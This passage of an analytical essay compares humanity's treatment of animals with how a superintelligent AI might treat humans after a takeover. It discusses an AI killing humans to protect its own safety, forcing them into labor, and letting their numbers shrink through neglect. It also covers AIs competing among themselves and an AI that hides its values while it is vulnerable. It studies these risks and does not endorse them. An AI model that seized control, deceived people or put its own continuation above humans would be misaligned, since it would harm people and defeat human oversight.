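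Human lack of interest also may not keep animals safe in the future. Most animals at deep-sea hydrothermal vents were safe from people as long as nobody had a reason to go there. Companies now hope to mine the minerals around the vents, and Fräßdorf reports that 125 of the 201 mollusk species assessed as living only at vents are threatened with extinction. More than 30 other deep-sea species are not threatened, because their known populations live in marine reserves where mining is illegal.

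### Hostility

People have set out to destroy some kinds of animals. Wolves kill sheep and cattle, so for centuries European rulers, and later American colonies, paid bounties for dead wolves. England had lost its wolves by about 1500. In the United States, federal hunters joined the campaign in 1915 with traps and poison, and by the 1960s the only wolves left in the 48 contiguous states lived in northern Minnesota and on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior. Tasmania's government paid more than 2,000 bounties for the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The government legally protected the species in 1936, about two months before the last known thylacine died in a zoo.

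The wolf has partly recovered. The United States protected it under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, and in 1995 and 1996 biologists released 31 wolves from Canada in Yellowstone National Park. In western Europe, wolves returned largely on their own, spreading from surviving populations in places such as the Italian Apennines after governments stopped the killing and farmers abandoned much of the marginal land. By then most voters lived in cities and kept no sheep. Europe now has more than 20,000 wolves. Livestock farmers remain less tolerant of them, and after years of their complaints the European Union loosened its protection of wolves in 2025.

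An AI would treat humans as people have treated wolves only if it saw them as a threat or a serious nuisance. Humans are more capable than wolves of being either, since they could build a rival AI or try to switch the existing one off. To protect them, the AI's partial concern would then have to outweigh its interest in its own safety, which is a stronger motive than a rancher's interest in a few calves.

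The wolf's return offers humans limited reassurance, because it depended on wolves surviving elsewhere. Wolves came back to Yellowstone because hunters had not reached all the wolves in Canada, and to France because some had survived in Italy. Britain, which wolves cannot reach on foot, still has none in the wild. After a takeover, an AI would have humans everywhere in its power, so if it killed them and later changed its mind, there might be no survivors from whom to restore the population.

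### Lost usefulness

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s. By 1960, cars, trucks and tractors had taken over their work, and about 3 million were left. Owners bred fewer foals and sold many adults for slaughter, some to makers of dog food. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but that it was too low to pay for their feed.

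The decline eventually reversed. Americans now keep between 6 and 7 million horses, mostly for riding, sport and company. But people do not like all horses equally. Heavy farm breeds had little use once farmers no longer needed them for plowing, and breeders of the Suffolk Punch, an English draft horse, registered only nine foals in 1966. Tens of millions of horses, donkeys and mules still work in poorer countries, where many farmers cannot afford a tractor.

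A few horses survive at public expense without working. In 1971, after a campaign in which thousands of schoolchildren wrote letters, Congress protected the wild horses of the American West. The federal government now spends well over $100 million a year managing them. Because it considers the range overcrowded, it rounds up thousands and keeps some 60,000 in corrals and rented pastures. Their case shows that people can remain concerned about animals decades after the animals stop being useful. The horses get more from people than most species do, but they did not choose the terms on which they live.

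Humans would share the fate of horses only if an AI first relied on human work and then found something better, and if humans depended on that work to survive. Horses did, because their owners controlled their feed and breeding. Humans today mostly do not depend on AI in this way. They own land and grow food, and many who do no paid work live on pensions, savings or family support. After a takeover, however, the AI would control the land and food supply too. Humans who were no longer useful to it would then survive only if it was fond of them, or at least willing to leave them enough to live on.

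A population can shrink without any killing. If horse owners had only stopped breeding horses and let the living ones die of old age, the population would still have collapsed within about thirty years. An AI could reduce the number of humans in the same slow way. People who mainly want to live out their own lives would much prefer this to slaughter, though it would still end human societies as they now exist.

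### Whether these reasons carry over to humans

One commenter in an online discussion of AI risk argued that the worst parts of the animal record should not apply to humans. Factory farming makes animals suffer as a side effect of getting something valuable from them, but humanity would not be useful to a superintelligence. People now care about preserving species, and those still dying out are mostly inconvenient and expensive to save, whereas a superintelligence would need few of its resources to keep humanity in existence. The commenter thought it plausible that AIs would let humans live if they retained some humanlike feeling from their training. Humans would still get only a trivial part of the reachable universe, because giving them more would use a great deal of the AIs' resources.

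The first half of this argument is strong, because farming a creature makes sense only while nothing else provides the same thing more cheaply. Soares made a similar point about cows. He thinks people keep them partly because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and that the cow population might collapse once companies can grow meat cheaply in laboratories. A superintelligence would be much better than today's food companies at finding substitutes. It could build machines for whatever work it wanted done that would not need sleep, schools or eighteen years to grow up. It is hard to think of anything it would want from eight billion humans for long.

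But an AI with no use for humans would lack a reason to keep them as well as a reason to exploit them. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627, while its domesticated descendants now number about 1.5 billion. Cattle have lost their freedom and usually die early, but their usefulness has protected them from extinction better than any concern people felt for the aurochs protected it. Humans who are of no use to an AI are unlikely to end up like battery hens, but they could still end up like the aurochs or the snail of Lake Pețea.

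An AI that had just taken over might also need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories until it had enough robots to replace them. Samuel Butler predicted that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people in this way. The period might be too short for anything like the breeding of modern chickens, which took decades even after thousands of years of domestication. But it would be long enough for forced labor, and people have treated other people terribly for the sake of labor. The treatment might be tolerable if the AI needed skilled and willing workers, and much worse if it needed only manual labor. Either way, the workers would stop being useful once the robots were ready, as horses did when engines replaced them.

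The commenter's claim that dying species are costly to save is true of only some species. One is the numbat, a small striped marsupial that eats termites, which was down to about 300 animals in the late 1970s. Australians have since brought it back to between 2,000 and 3,000 by breeding it in captivity, fencing reserves and killing foxes and feral cats. The Namibian's *Species' ingenious survival strategies no match for human destruction* notes that it still occupies only 0.04% of its original range and that the work has to continue. By contrast, many of the snails on the Red List each live in a single spring or cave. People could often have left a spring alone at very little expense, but most had never heard of the snail, and those who had rarely decided where to pump water. Humans would be better placed than these snails in at least one respect, because a superintelligence would know that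 they exist and what they need.

Some larger animals have recovered once saving them became affordable. Euronews' *How sei whales and Arabian oryx came back from the brink* (2026) reports on two of them. By the time the International Whaling Commission halted commercial whaling in 1986, petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in most of its uses, so few countries had much to lose. One of the commenter's opponents in the same discussion wrote that people have only ever spared animals that did not compete with them for anything worth having, or that people could not wipe out. That is too sweeping, since Europeans tolerate wolves that eat their sheep and Americans pay to feed wild horses. The claim is closer to the truth for most of history, and even today the exceptions rarely cost the average person more than a few dollars a year.

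Whether a species is too costly to save also depends on how much people care about it. The Financing Nature report estimated that reversing the loss of biodiversity by 2030 would cost $722 billion to $967 billion a year. That was several times what the world was spending, but only about 1% of world output. Humanity could afford it but has so far preferred to spend the money on other things.

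## Why weak concern gives way when interests conflict

People who wish animals well can harm them without any change of heart, because concern is only one consideration and others can outweigh it. Suppose a stronger party gives a weaker one's welfare a weight *w* compared with its own, where 1 would mean equal weight. Being spared is worth *B* to the weaker party and costs the stronger party *C*. The stronger party then spares the weaker one only if

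*w* × *B* > *C*.

Suppose planners give a deer's welfare a hundredth of the weight they give a driver's. A highway through a forest would reduce the deer's welfare by 50,000 units, while a detour would reduce drivers' welfare by 1,000 units through extra time and fuel. The deer's loss counts for only 500, so the planners build through the forest, as they would if they gave deer no weight at all. They would have to more than double the weight they give deer before they chose the detour. But if a wildlife tunnel would reduce drivers' welfare by 100 units and prevent a loss of 20,000 units for the deer, the same planners would build it.

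*Accommodation* means that a stronger being gives something up to leave a weaker one the resources and conditions it needs. Whether partial concern leads to accommodation depends as much on *C* as on *w*, and *C* can change quickly. In a 2025 post about how many people would die after an AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that very little motivation might be enough to stop an AI from killing people as a by-product of industrial expansion. It would probably not be enough if killing people made the takeover more likely to succeed. The AI's concern could be the same in both cases, but in the second, sparing people would put everything else it wanted at risk.

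### Two forms of weak concern

An AI that took over might become far richer than humanity has ever been. Whether that would help humans depends on how its concern for them changed as it grew richer.

*Budget-share concern* devotes a fixed fraction of one's resources to others, however rich one is. Let *x* be what an agent spends on its own aims and *y* the amount of help it buys for others, at a price *p* per unit. The agent maximizes

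U = (1 − *a*) ln *x* + *a* ln *y*.

The logarithm, ln, means that each further unit adds less than the one before. An extra dollar spent on the agent's own aims adds (1 − *a*)/*x*, and an extra dollar spent on help adds *a*/(*py*). If one of these were larger, the agent could do better by moving a dollar to that use, so they are equal at the best split. With total wealth *M* = *x* + *py*, this gives *py* = *aM*, so the agent spends the share *a* of its wealth on others at any wealth and any price.

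*Fixed-value concern* puts a set value on others' welfare and yields whenever something worth more is available. It corresponds to

U = *x* + *v*·*y*,

where *v* is what a unit of help is worth to the agent. Each unit adds *v* and uses up *p* that the agent could have spent on its own aims. If *p* is greater than *v*, the agent buys no help at all, and its wealth makes no difference.

Suppose helping means keeping a hen out of a cage for a year. One agent has *a* = 0.001, and the other values each hen's year at *v* = $3.

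| Wealth | Price per hen | Budget-share agent | Fixed-value agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2 | Spends $50 on 25 hens | Frees every hen it can afford |
| $50,000 | $5 | Spends $50 on 10 hens | Spends nothing |
| $50 billion | $5 | Spends $50 million on 10 million hens | Spends nothing |

At $2 a hen, the fixed-value agent is much more generous than the other agent, but at $5 it acts as if it did not care about hens. To spare humans, a powerful AI would have to give up whatever else it could do with the same matter, energy and time. Better technology might mean giving up more, because the AI would have more valuable things to do with those resources.

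Budget-share concern can also fail, because living things need a minimum amount of resources to survive. Suppose an AI took over an economy that produced $100 trillion a year and devoted a millionth of it to humans. Eight billion people would get about one cent each. If it takes $1,000 a year to keep a person alive, the economy would have to grow 80,000-fold before a millionth of it was enough for everyone. A commenter in an earlier online discussion raised this problem, noting that humans would take up the largest share of an AI's resources at the start. An AI that planned far ahead could count its future wealth as part of its budget and pay for humans early, but an AI that cared mainly about the near term would not.

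### Peaches and apples

One critic replied to Greenblatt's post that it is a fallacy to assume an AI that cares slightly about humans would spend a slight percentage of its resources on them. Suppose that by preserving Earth now, the AI would lose one galaxy it could have colonized later. That galaxy might be only a billionth of everything within reach, but it would still contain a hundred billion stars. The critic compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. The shopper just eats peaches, rather than devoting 1% of the pantry to apples. Even a shopper who likes some variety might stop at five favorite fruits and never get to apples if they ranked tenth.

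The critic concluded that small amounts of motivation have no effect by default, unless the AI also has something like strongly diminishing returns on its other aims or a drive for variety. The critic also offered a toy model in which an AI chooses partly at random but is more likely to choose what it wants more. If it would preserve Earth 1% of the time in a single decision, and it reconsiders at each of three steps in a longer plan, it will stick with preserving Earth only one time in a million. An AI's quick answer about what it would choose might therefore overstate how often its long plans would leave Earth alone.

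Greenblatt answered that the fruit example describes a slight preference, whereas by slight caring he meant caring enough to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He agreed that the value of a galaxy could outweigh a slight preference for preserving Earth, and that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep the humans using some of it. But he said that people often care about more than final arrangements. He thought even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

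The two did not settle which form was more natural. The critic thought that caring in proportion to one's resources describes people well but is a poor fit for AI systems that developers train by reward. Greenblatt denied assuming diminishing returns. The logarithm in the equation for budget-share concern builds in diminishing returns, but an agent could get much the same result by following a rule, such as never killing existing beings when sparing them would take only a tiny fraction of what it has. His argument seems to need either diminishing returns or a rule of this kind.

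The critic's remaining objection was that an AI acting on small motives might also have small motives to use Earth in ways that killed everyone, such as saving the ecosystem or filling the planet with intelligent life. Greenblatt replied that he had allowed for this, and that an AI could keep humans alive with few resources even while doing something that destroyed the planet.

People show both forms of concern toward animals. A shopper choosing eggs acts much like the fixed-value agent, buying the cage-free carton only if the extra cost is below some limit. If shoppers have different limits, cage-free eggs should lose buyers as the price difference grows, as Lusk projected. Charity looks more like a budget share. Americans have given away roughly 2% of national output for decades, while output per person has more than doubled. Most of that money goes to human causes, so it is only indirect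 evidence about animals.

### Spending that does harm

Neither equation includes the harm an agent does while pursuing its own aims. This is where the objection from the 2023 exchange comes in, that people put far more into producing meat, cheese and eggs than into protecting animals. Let each dollar of help do animals an amount of good *g*, and let the average dollar that people spend on themselves do an amount of harm *h*. A budget-share agent leaves animals better off overall only if

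*a* × *g* > (1 − *a*) × *h*.

If an agent spends a thousandth of its money on helping animals, each of those dollars has to do more than 999 times as much good as an ordinary dollar does harm for the animals to benefit overall. If it spends a millionth, each dollar of help has to do about a million times as much. These ratios don't depend on total wealth, because a richer agent does more good and more harm in the same proportion. Where the harm is greater, growth makes the animals worse off, even as spending to help them rises.

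An agent that counted the harm as part of *y* would behave differently. With the logarithmic form, it would limit its own spending before the animals' condition fell to zero, because no gain to itself could make up for that. People mostly do not make this comparison. Someone can give $50 to an animal shelter and spend $800 on meat in the same year without ever weighing the two against each other.

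The objection is strongest against an AI that does most of its building on Earth. If it used nearly all its resources elsewhere in space, most of its activity would do humans no harm, and even a tiny amount of help might outweigh the harm from the rest. But it would first have to get through its early growth on Earth without killing everyone.

### Concern that bends to interest

In the trade-off rule, the stronger party acts on its own estimate of *B*, what the weaker party stands to lose. If wanting something from an animal lowers that estimate, concern will be weakest when the animal most needs it. Psychologists have looked for this effect in the meat paradox, their term for the fact that people care about animals and eat them anyway.

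*The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010) reports an early experiment that had participants eat either dried beef or dried nuts. Those who ate beef then felt less obligation to show moral concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status.

In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues followed this with three studies of Australian students. In the first, 63 meat-eaters rated the mental capacities of 32 animals and their own willingness to eat each one. The more mind an animal seemed to have, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42). This result does not show that appetite changes belief, because people might avoid eating animals they already believe to have minds.

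In the second study, 66 students saw a picture of a cow or a sheep and read that it would go to another paddock to graze. They later saw the other animal and read that it would go to slaughter. Each time, they rated the animal's capacities, such as fear, joy and planning, from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 4.30 for the grazing animal to 4.08 for the one going to slaughter, an effect size of *d* = 0.40. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

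The third study tested whether people's own interest affected how they rated animals' minds. With a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them, 120 students wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket. Some expected to taste the meat afterward and others an apple. Ratings of the animals' minds fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those expecting meat but barely changed among those expecting an apple (4.40 to 4.38). Students whose ratings fell further also reported slightly fewer negative feelings, which fits the researchers' explanation that people play down animals' minds to escape an uncomfortable conflict.

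*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat-eaters. The correlation between how much mind people attributed to an animal and their willingness to eat it was almost the same as in the original (−0.45). Mind ratings fell from 4.81 to 4.66 when the animal was going to slaughter, a somewhat smaller effect than in the original (*d* = 0.30). The paper did not repeat the third study, although that study provides the most direct evidence that expecting to benefit changes people's judgment.

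In both versions of the second study, everyone rated the grazing animal first, so ratings could have fallen because people were answering the same questions twice. The steady ratings of the students who expected an apple are some evidence against this. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, varied the order in the first of two studies and still found a drop among 311 Americans, though a much smaller one (*d* = 0.15). Their second study, with 232 people, found an overall effect of 0.11. Ratings fell significantly among those who saw a picture of an animal being slaughtered, but not among those who only read that the animal was about to be slaughtered. People who felt closer to animals did not react more strongly, although the researchers had expected them to because they should feel more conflict.

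Thinking of an animal as food may weaken people's concern for it even when they have no self-interest at stake. In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing* (Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian, 2011), 80 Americans read about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea. None of them had ever been there, let alone eaten the animal. Those who read that local people ate it thought it less able to suffer than did those who read about it only as a wild animal. Whether people hunted the kangaroos or gathered ones that storms had knocked out of trees made no difference.

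Ratings of cows, sheep and pigs shifted by only about 0.1 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, though the difference for the tree kangaroo was larger. All of these experiments recorded people's opinions on a single occasion, not how they treat animals. Bastian and colleagues suggest that repeated experience may lead to a lasting view, for example among butchers and farmers. The long-run effect could therefore be larger, but none of these studies tested this. The ordinary trade-off probably explains more of what happens to farm animals than any change in people's beliefs about them, since most participants still credited cows and sheep with a good deal of mental life and presumably continued to eat them.

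A superintelligence would be unlikely to misjudge whether humans can suffer, and it might have no guilt to relieve. The tree kangaroo result is harder to dismiss, because an AI could know what humans feel and still ignore their feelings in its plans once it had classed them as a source of material.

### Competition

Competition can defeat even strong concern. Suppose eggs sell for $2.00 a dozen and cost $1.80 to produce with caged hens or $2.30 without cages. A farmer who loves hens might happily give up the 20-cent profit, but removing the cages would mean losing 30 cents on every dozen. The farmer can either return to using cages or go bankrupt and lose the customers to a less scrupulous neighbor, and hens end up in cages either way. In such a market, the treatment of hens depends on what the least caring producers are willing to do, and the average farmer's feelings have little influence.

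In 1999 the United Kingdom banned stalls that hold pregnant sows too tightly to turn around, years before the rest of the European Union restricted them. Shops could still sell pork from countries that used the stalls, so British farmers had to compete with it. Britain's breeding herd shrank by more than a third over the following decade, partly because of the ban and partly because of a strong pound and outbreaks of disease. California's Proposition 12 avoids this kind of competition within the state because it applies to eggs sold there, wherever the hens live.

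Several people have made the same argument about AI. In one online discussion, a commenter predicted that many AIs would compete for resources and build successors, some caring a little more about humans than others. The AIs best at seizing resources would multiply, and the commenter thought "minute slivers of caring" would be especially likely to disappear. Another commenter expected AIs to modify themselves to eliminate wasteful uses of resources, including resources used for humans.

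How fast this would happen depends on how much the caring AIs spend on humans. Suppose two AIs start out equal and reinvest everything they do not spend on humans. One spends nothing on humans, and the other spends a fixed share of its output. The table shows the caring AI's size once its rival has doubled 100 times. That much growth would take humanity's present energy use to the output of more than a million galaxies.

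| Share spent on humans | Size compared with the uncaring AI |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% |
| One millionth | 99.993% |

Steady competition of this kind eliminates generous AIs but has little effect on one that gives away only a millionth of its resources. The commenter's prediction about very weak caring therefore seems wrong if the only disadvantage of such caring is slightly slower growth.

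Weak concern would more plausibly give way if sparing humans delayed an AI at the start. An AI with no rivals might lose a month getting people out of the way of its factories, which by Greenblatt's estimate would reduce its long-run resources by well under a billionth. If it were racing a rival whose economy doubled every year, the same delay would leave it about 6% smaller than the rival for as long as both grew at the same rate. If the rival could then attack and destroy it, the AI might lose everything by sparing humans, even if they needed very little.

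The same commenter suggested that an AI with unusual values could behave just like its most ruthless competitors while it was vulnerable, and act on those values much later, once the AIs had made secure agreements with each other. That might work well for an AI that wanted to fill galaxies with sculpture, but humans would need help during the ruthless period and might not survive it.

*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) points out that human values are a product of the harsh competition that shaped all life. Those values include kindness, so competition evidently does not always destroy it. But human kindness probably evolved because people depended on their children, relatives and neighbors, who could return a favor or punish a betrayal. Competing AIs might become considerate of each other for similar reasons, but they would have little such reason to be considerate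 of humans. It would be lucky if their consideration extended to humans anyway, as some human kindness has extended to dogs and whales.

### One AI instead of many

If a single AI held all power, it could take an extra month, or leave the Earth alone, without falling behind a competitor. Several AIs that could make and enforce agreements would be in much the same position, like farmers who are all bound by the same welfare law. Sparing humans would then only use up resources, and an AI with budget-share concern might well give up that much. An AI with fixed-value concern still wouldn't spare them if it had a better use for the resources.

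If a single AI were in charge, humans would also have only one chance at finding an AI that cared. Suppose that any given AI has a 10% chance of caring enough to protect them. With ten independent AIs, the chance that at least one cares is 65%, which would be enough if one AI could protect people by itself, for example by sheltering and feeding them on its own territory. But if any one AI could ruin the atmosphere for everyone, all ten would have to care enough to hold back, and the chance of that is one in ten billion. Greenblatt similarly expected industrial expansion to go ahead if even some of the AIs wanted it, unless the others coordinated or fought to stop them. Developers often train their systems in similar ways, so the ten AIs would not really be independent, and both figures would be closer to 10%.

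A single AI's motives could still compete with each other. Another commenter under Greenblatt's post accepted that today's language models seem to have several motivations, including kindness toward humans, but gave about even odds that an AI able to reason about its own goals would end up pursuing only the strongest one. An AI that began with budget-share concern could then stop spending anything on humans, like the shopper who eats only peaches.

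## Being cared about and getting what one wants

A stronger being can care a great deal about a weaker one and still give it a life it would not choose, because what the stronger being cares about may not be what the weaker one wants. A dog's owner may care about its company, looks, health or breed. The dog shares only some of these interests, and caring more about the others will not help it and may harm it.

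### Animals that people are fond of

Pugs, French bulldogs and English bulldogs have flat faces because breeders selected for them. A round forehead, large eyes and a small nose make the dogs look like babies, which people find appealing. But the short skull leaves little room for the soft tissue of the nose and throat, and many of the dogs struggle to breathe. *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* (Packer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 2,168 owners of these three breeds, most of them in Britain. The owners were extremely close to their dogs. The dogs' median age was about two years, yet 20% had already had surgery for a problem linked to their shape, and 36.5% had trouble coping with heat. Even so, 71% of owners rated their dog's health as very good or the best possible.

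Demand from people who adore flat-faced dogs keeps breeders producing them, so more affection of this kind means more dogs that struggle to breathe. But a puppy from different parents would be a different dog, so breeding does not flatten the face of a dog that would otherwise have had a long muzzle. Breeding is therefore more like an AI remaking humanity over several generations than one harming people already alive.

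Neutering is harder to judge. It prevents unwanted litters and some diseases, but it also makes dogs easier to live with, and no dog can weigh the benefits against the loss. Proschowsky, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners*, surveyed 452 owners of French bulldogs and found that 36% of the dogs were neutered. (BOAS is the breathing disorder common in flat-faced dogs.) In the mainly British survey, the figure for the same breed was about 53%. Since the dogs presumably want the same things in both countries, the difference seems to owe a good deal to custom.

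Zoo animals get food, medical care and protection from predators, but often very little space. The biologists Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason calculated in 2003 that a typical polar bear enclosure is about a millionth the size of the smallest range a wild polar bear uses. Zookeepers who care about the same animals also disagree about what is good for them, and they can't ask the animals. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe named Marius because his genes were already common in the European breeding program. The zoo preferred to let its animals mate and raise young, and to kill the surplus. American zoos mostly rely on contraception, which avoids the killing but keeps many adults from ever having young.

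The United States, like New Zealand, kills some animals to save other species. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years, because they were displacing the rarer northern spotted owl. The people behind the plan care about owls, but a barred owl gains nothing from the survival of spotted owls. An AI that valued humans only as a species might likewise see most of them as dispensable.

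### Soares's argument about pseudokindness

*Pseudokindness* is Soares's word for caring about satisfying the preferences of existing weaker agents. Christiano had called this kindness in their 2023 exchange, but Soares thought that word had too many other associations. He granted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on pseudokindness of exactly the right sort, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that this would happen, for roughly the following reasons.

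1. There are many ways to care about what weaker agents want.
2. Most of them do not give those agents what they would choose after careful thought.
3. The stronger agent's other preferences distort whatever weak concern it has.
4. So an AI that cares about humans a little, in some way or other, will probably not give them a good future.

An AI that wants to satisfy human preferences has to decide what counts as a preference. It could go by what people ask for, what their behavior suggests, or what they would want if they knew more and thought for longer. In an example from Soares, an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up, though the baby has no view on that.

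*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* develops the point. It is part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works. They suppose that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want" and describe several ways this could go wrong.

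| What the AI goes by | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Any wish that anyone makes | Someone wishes for the destruction of humanity |
| Everything people now seem to want | The AI also satisfies desires for revenge that people might have outgrown |
| What people valued when developers trained the AI | The values of the 2020s stay in force for tens of thousands of years |
| What people come to want as they change | The AI steers the changes toward its own tastes |

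Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations. They actually expect that an AI would not acquire such a preference in the first place.

Soares used fish to illustrate how other preferences can distort concern. He said he might pay $5 for all the fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship. Suppose he values the plain version at 10 and the friendship version at 13, of which 8 comes from the fish getting what they want and 5 from the friendship. He will choose the friendship version, and a larger budget will only buy more of it. He would choose the plain version only if he cared about the fish's wishes more than two and a half times as much. Weak concern is therefore easier to distort than strong concern, however much the agent can spend.

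The If Anyone Builds It supplement adds examples to Soares's comparison between an AI that remakes humans to its taste and people who alter the nature they preserve. Given the power, even conservation-minded humans might get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anesthetize animals while parasitic larvae eat into their flesh. The United States did something similar in the twentieth century when it eradicated the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living mammals, by releasing vast numbers of sterile flies. The main purpose, however, was to protect cattle.

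Eradicating screwworms is bad for screwworms and good for deer, so it is not simply a case of concern going wrong. Weaker beings often want incompatible things, and someone who cares about all of them has to choose. An AI that cared equally about every weaker being would also have to choose, and it might side with chickens over humans, who keep billions of animals in conditions that the animals would presumably escape if they could.

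The long list of possible misreadings is weak evidence that an AI would adopt one of them. Waiters could also misread an order for coffee in countless ways, but they rarely do. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people understand each other's requests easily because they share an enormous number of values, which an AI might not share. The likelihood of each misreading depends on how the AI came to care about humans.

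### Asking people and leaving them alone

Christiano thought Soares had greatly overstated how hard it is to care about creatures in a way they would welcome. He argued that if ordinary people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate the help, the people will try something else. He imagined humans arriving among a weaker species that could communicate clearly and whose wishes were about as consistent as human ones. If the humans had nothing to gain by killing these creatures and cared about them a little, he expected the humans to ask what they wanted, learn that they did not want to die, and let them live. He thought this would require some respect for the creatures' autonomy but no theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. He allowed that some utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total welfare, might "help" in ways that most people would find as bad as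 murder, but he considered such utilitarians unusual.

Soares pictured creatures that agree to each step of the help they are given but end up somewhere they would have rejected if they had seen it at the outset. This worried him more than help that the creatures hated from the start. He said many teenagers hold foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power. Another participant asked why a cautious helper would hand out such power, since a helper that withheld it would at worst just leave the creatures alone. Someone else in the thread proposed noninterference as a first approximation of pseudokindness. The stronger party would set aside some resources and let the weaker beings use them to run their own affairs.

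Christiano's reply is more convincing about survival than about freedom. As another commenter observed, almost any method of working out what humans want would show that most of them do not want to die. It is harder to rule out an AI changing humans gradually, with everyone's consent. Soares said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to expect a misaligned AI to keep humans alive and warp them instead of killing them.

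Carlsmith describes niceness much as Christiano does, as giving other agents' values some weight in their own right. If aliens do not want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, whatever one might like to do with their planet. He contrasts this with "meddling preferences", which concern what others do in a space that is properly theirs. He imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend their money making paperclips. A tolerant neighbor may think this a waste but will let them carry on. The neighbor would still intervene if they were abusing a child.

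Such tolerance requires some agreement about what belongs to whom. Carlsmith asks, but doesn't settle, whether wild animals have a right to their territory. Humans have mostly acted as if animals have no such right. Leaving others alone is also an option only if they can manage by themselves. A pug can't survive without people, and a herd of deer needs people to leave it enough land. After a takeover, humans would need the AI to leave them farmland, breathable air and a tolerable climate, so it would have to limit its own plans as well as not interfere with theirs.

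### Whether kindness would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised a different doubt in the 2023 exchange. He thought it plausible, though on balance unlikely, that an AI of roughly human ability would care about existing beings in a way that people would recognize. But he expected the AI to lose this concern as it thought for longer, gained power and revised its picture of the world. "Agent", "existing", "weak" and "preference" might all turn out to be confused ideas. He compared the AI to modern people who do nothing for the gods in the sky. This might shock an ancestor, but they do nothing because they no longer think gods are a useful way to describe the world, not because they have become harsh.

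Habryka expected that, on reflection, he would probably give no special weight to beings that happen to be alive now. He might end up caring about some ideal of a rat that was not much like a real rat. Christiano took him to be predicting that people who reflected for long enough would want to destroy existing agents and replace them with something better. Habryka rejected this summary. His point was that reflection would be chaotic and lead different minds to different conclusions.

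Greenblatt still thought the argument implied that humans, after reflection, would choose to end human life, which he found implausible. He might accept his own nonexistence if the resources could do more good elsewhere, but he would probably keep alive anyone who wanted to live, and he thought most humans or aliens would do the same. He also expected many of them to make trades or binding commitments before they finished reflecting. Another participant argued that an AI that started with any kindness would steer its reflection toward something still recognizably kind. Habryka answered that the process need not feel wrong to whoever is going through it. Many people have reasoned their way to the view that only pleasure and suffering matter without being horrified by their reasoning, though it horrifies him.

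The comparison with gods is weaker than it looks, because most people who stopped serving the old gods had concluded that those gods did not exist. An AI would have no such reason to stop caring about humans, who would still exist and want to live. The rat is a better example, since it is unclear what a rat wants beyond the next few hours.

Gary Francione, an American legal scholar who has spent decades thinking about animals, concludes that humans should stop breeding pets altogether, and accepts that this would mean a future without dogs. He also holds that people must look after the dogs already alive. Reflection has led him far from ordinary fondness for dogs, as Habryka would predict, but he still wants existing dogs protected, as Greenblatt would predict. His views are weak evidence because he is only one philosopher, and they may not show how a nonhuman mind would reason.

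### Ignorance and disregard

Animals mostly cannot tell people what they want, so owners guess. For *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog?*, Frehner and Hartnack (2026) interviewed 16 owners of flat-faced (brachycephalic) dogs in Switzerland and southern Germany. One man believed that his pug answered questions by blinking once for yes and twice for no. A woman had never tried agility training with her dog because she thought it was too lazy, and she imagined it saying that it didn't fancy that sort of thing. She may have mistaken shortness of breath for laziness.

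A human in the dog's position could explain the problem. How much this would help depends on whether animals suffer because people misunderstand them or because people understand and don't change what they do. Owners of flat-faced dogs do some of each. In the Danish survey, 56% said that French bulldogs are less healthy than other breeds, but 64% considered their own dog healthier than other French bulldogs. Frehner and Hartnack, who also found that owners knew about the health problems and had reasons to justify having their own dog, concluded that laws were needed as well as education.

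Seeing a dog suffer seems to change some minds. *Awareness, experiences, and opinions by owners, breeders, show judges, and veterinarians* (2024) compares 152 owners whose flat-faced dogs had shown signs of illness linked to their shape with 313 owners whose dogs had not. In the first group, 88% agreed at least partly with banning dogs with such short noses from breeding, compared with 69% in the second. Self-interest may reduce support for a ban. Only 55% of breeders of flat-faced dogs supported one, compared with 88% of breeders of other dogs. Since July 2025, Danish law has allowed breeders to use pugs and bulldogs only if a breathing test finds no more than mild obstruction.

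Farming is a clearer case of disregard. A hen about to lay will push through a heavily weighted door to reach a nest. Researchers have known for decades how badly hens want nests, yet most of the world's laying hens still live in cages, usually without one. Ignorance explains more of the harm to obscure animals such as spring snails than it does of the harm to hens.

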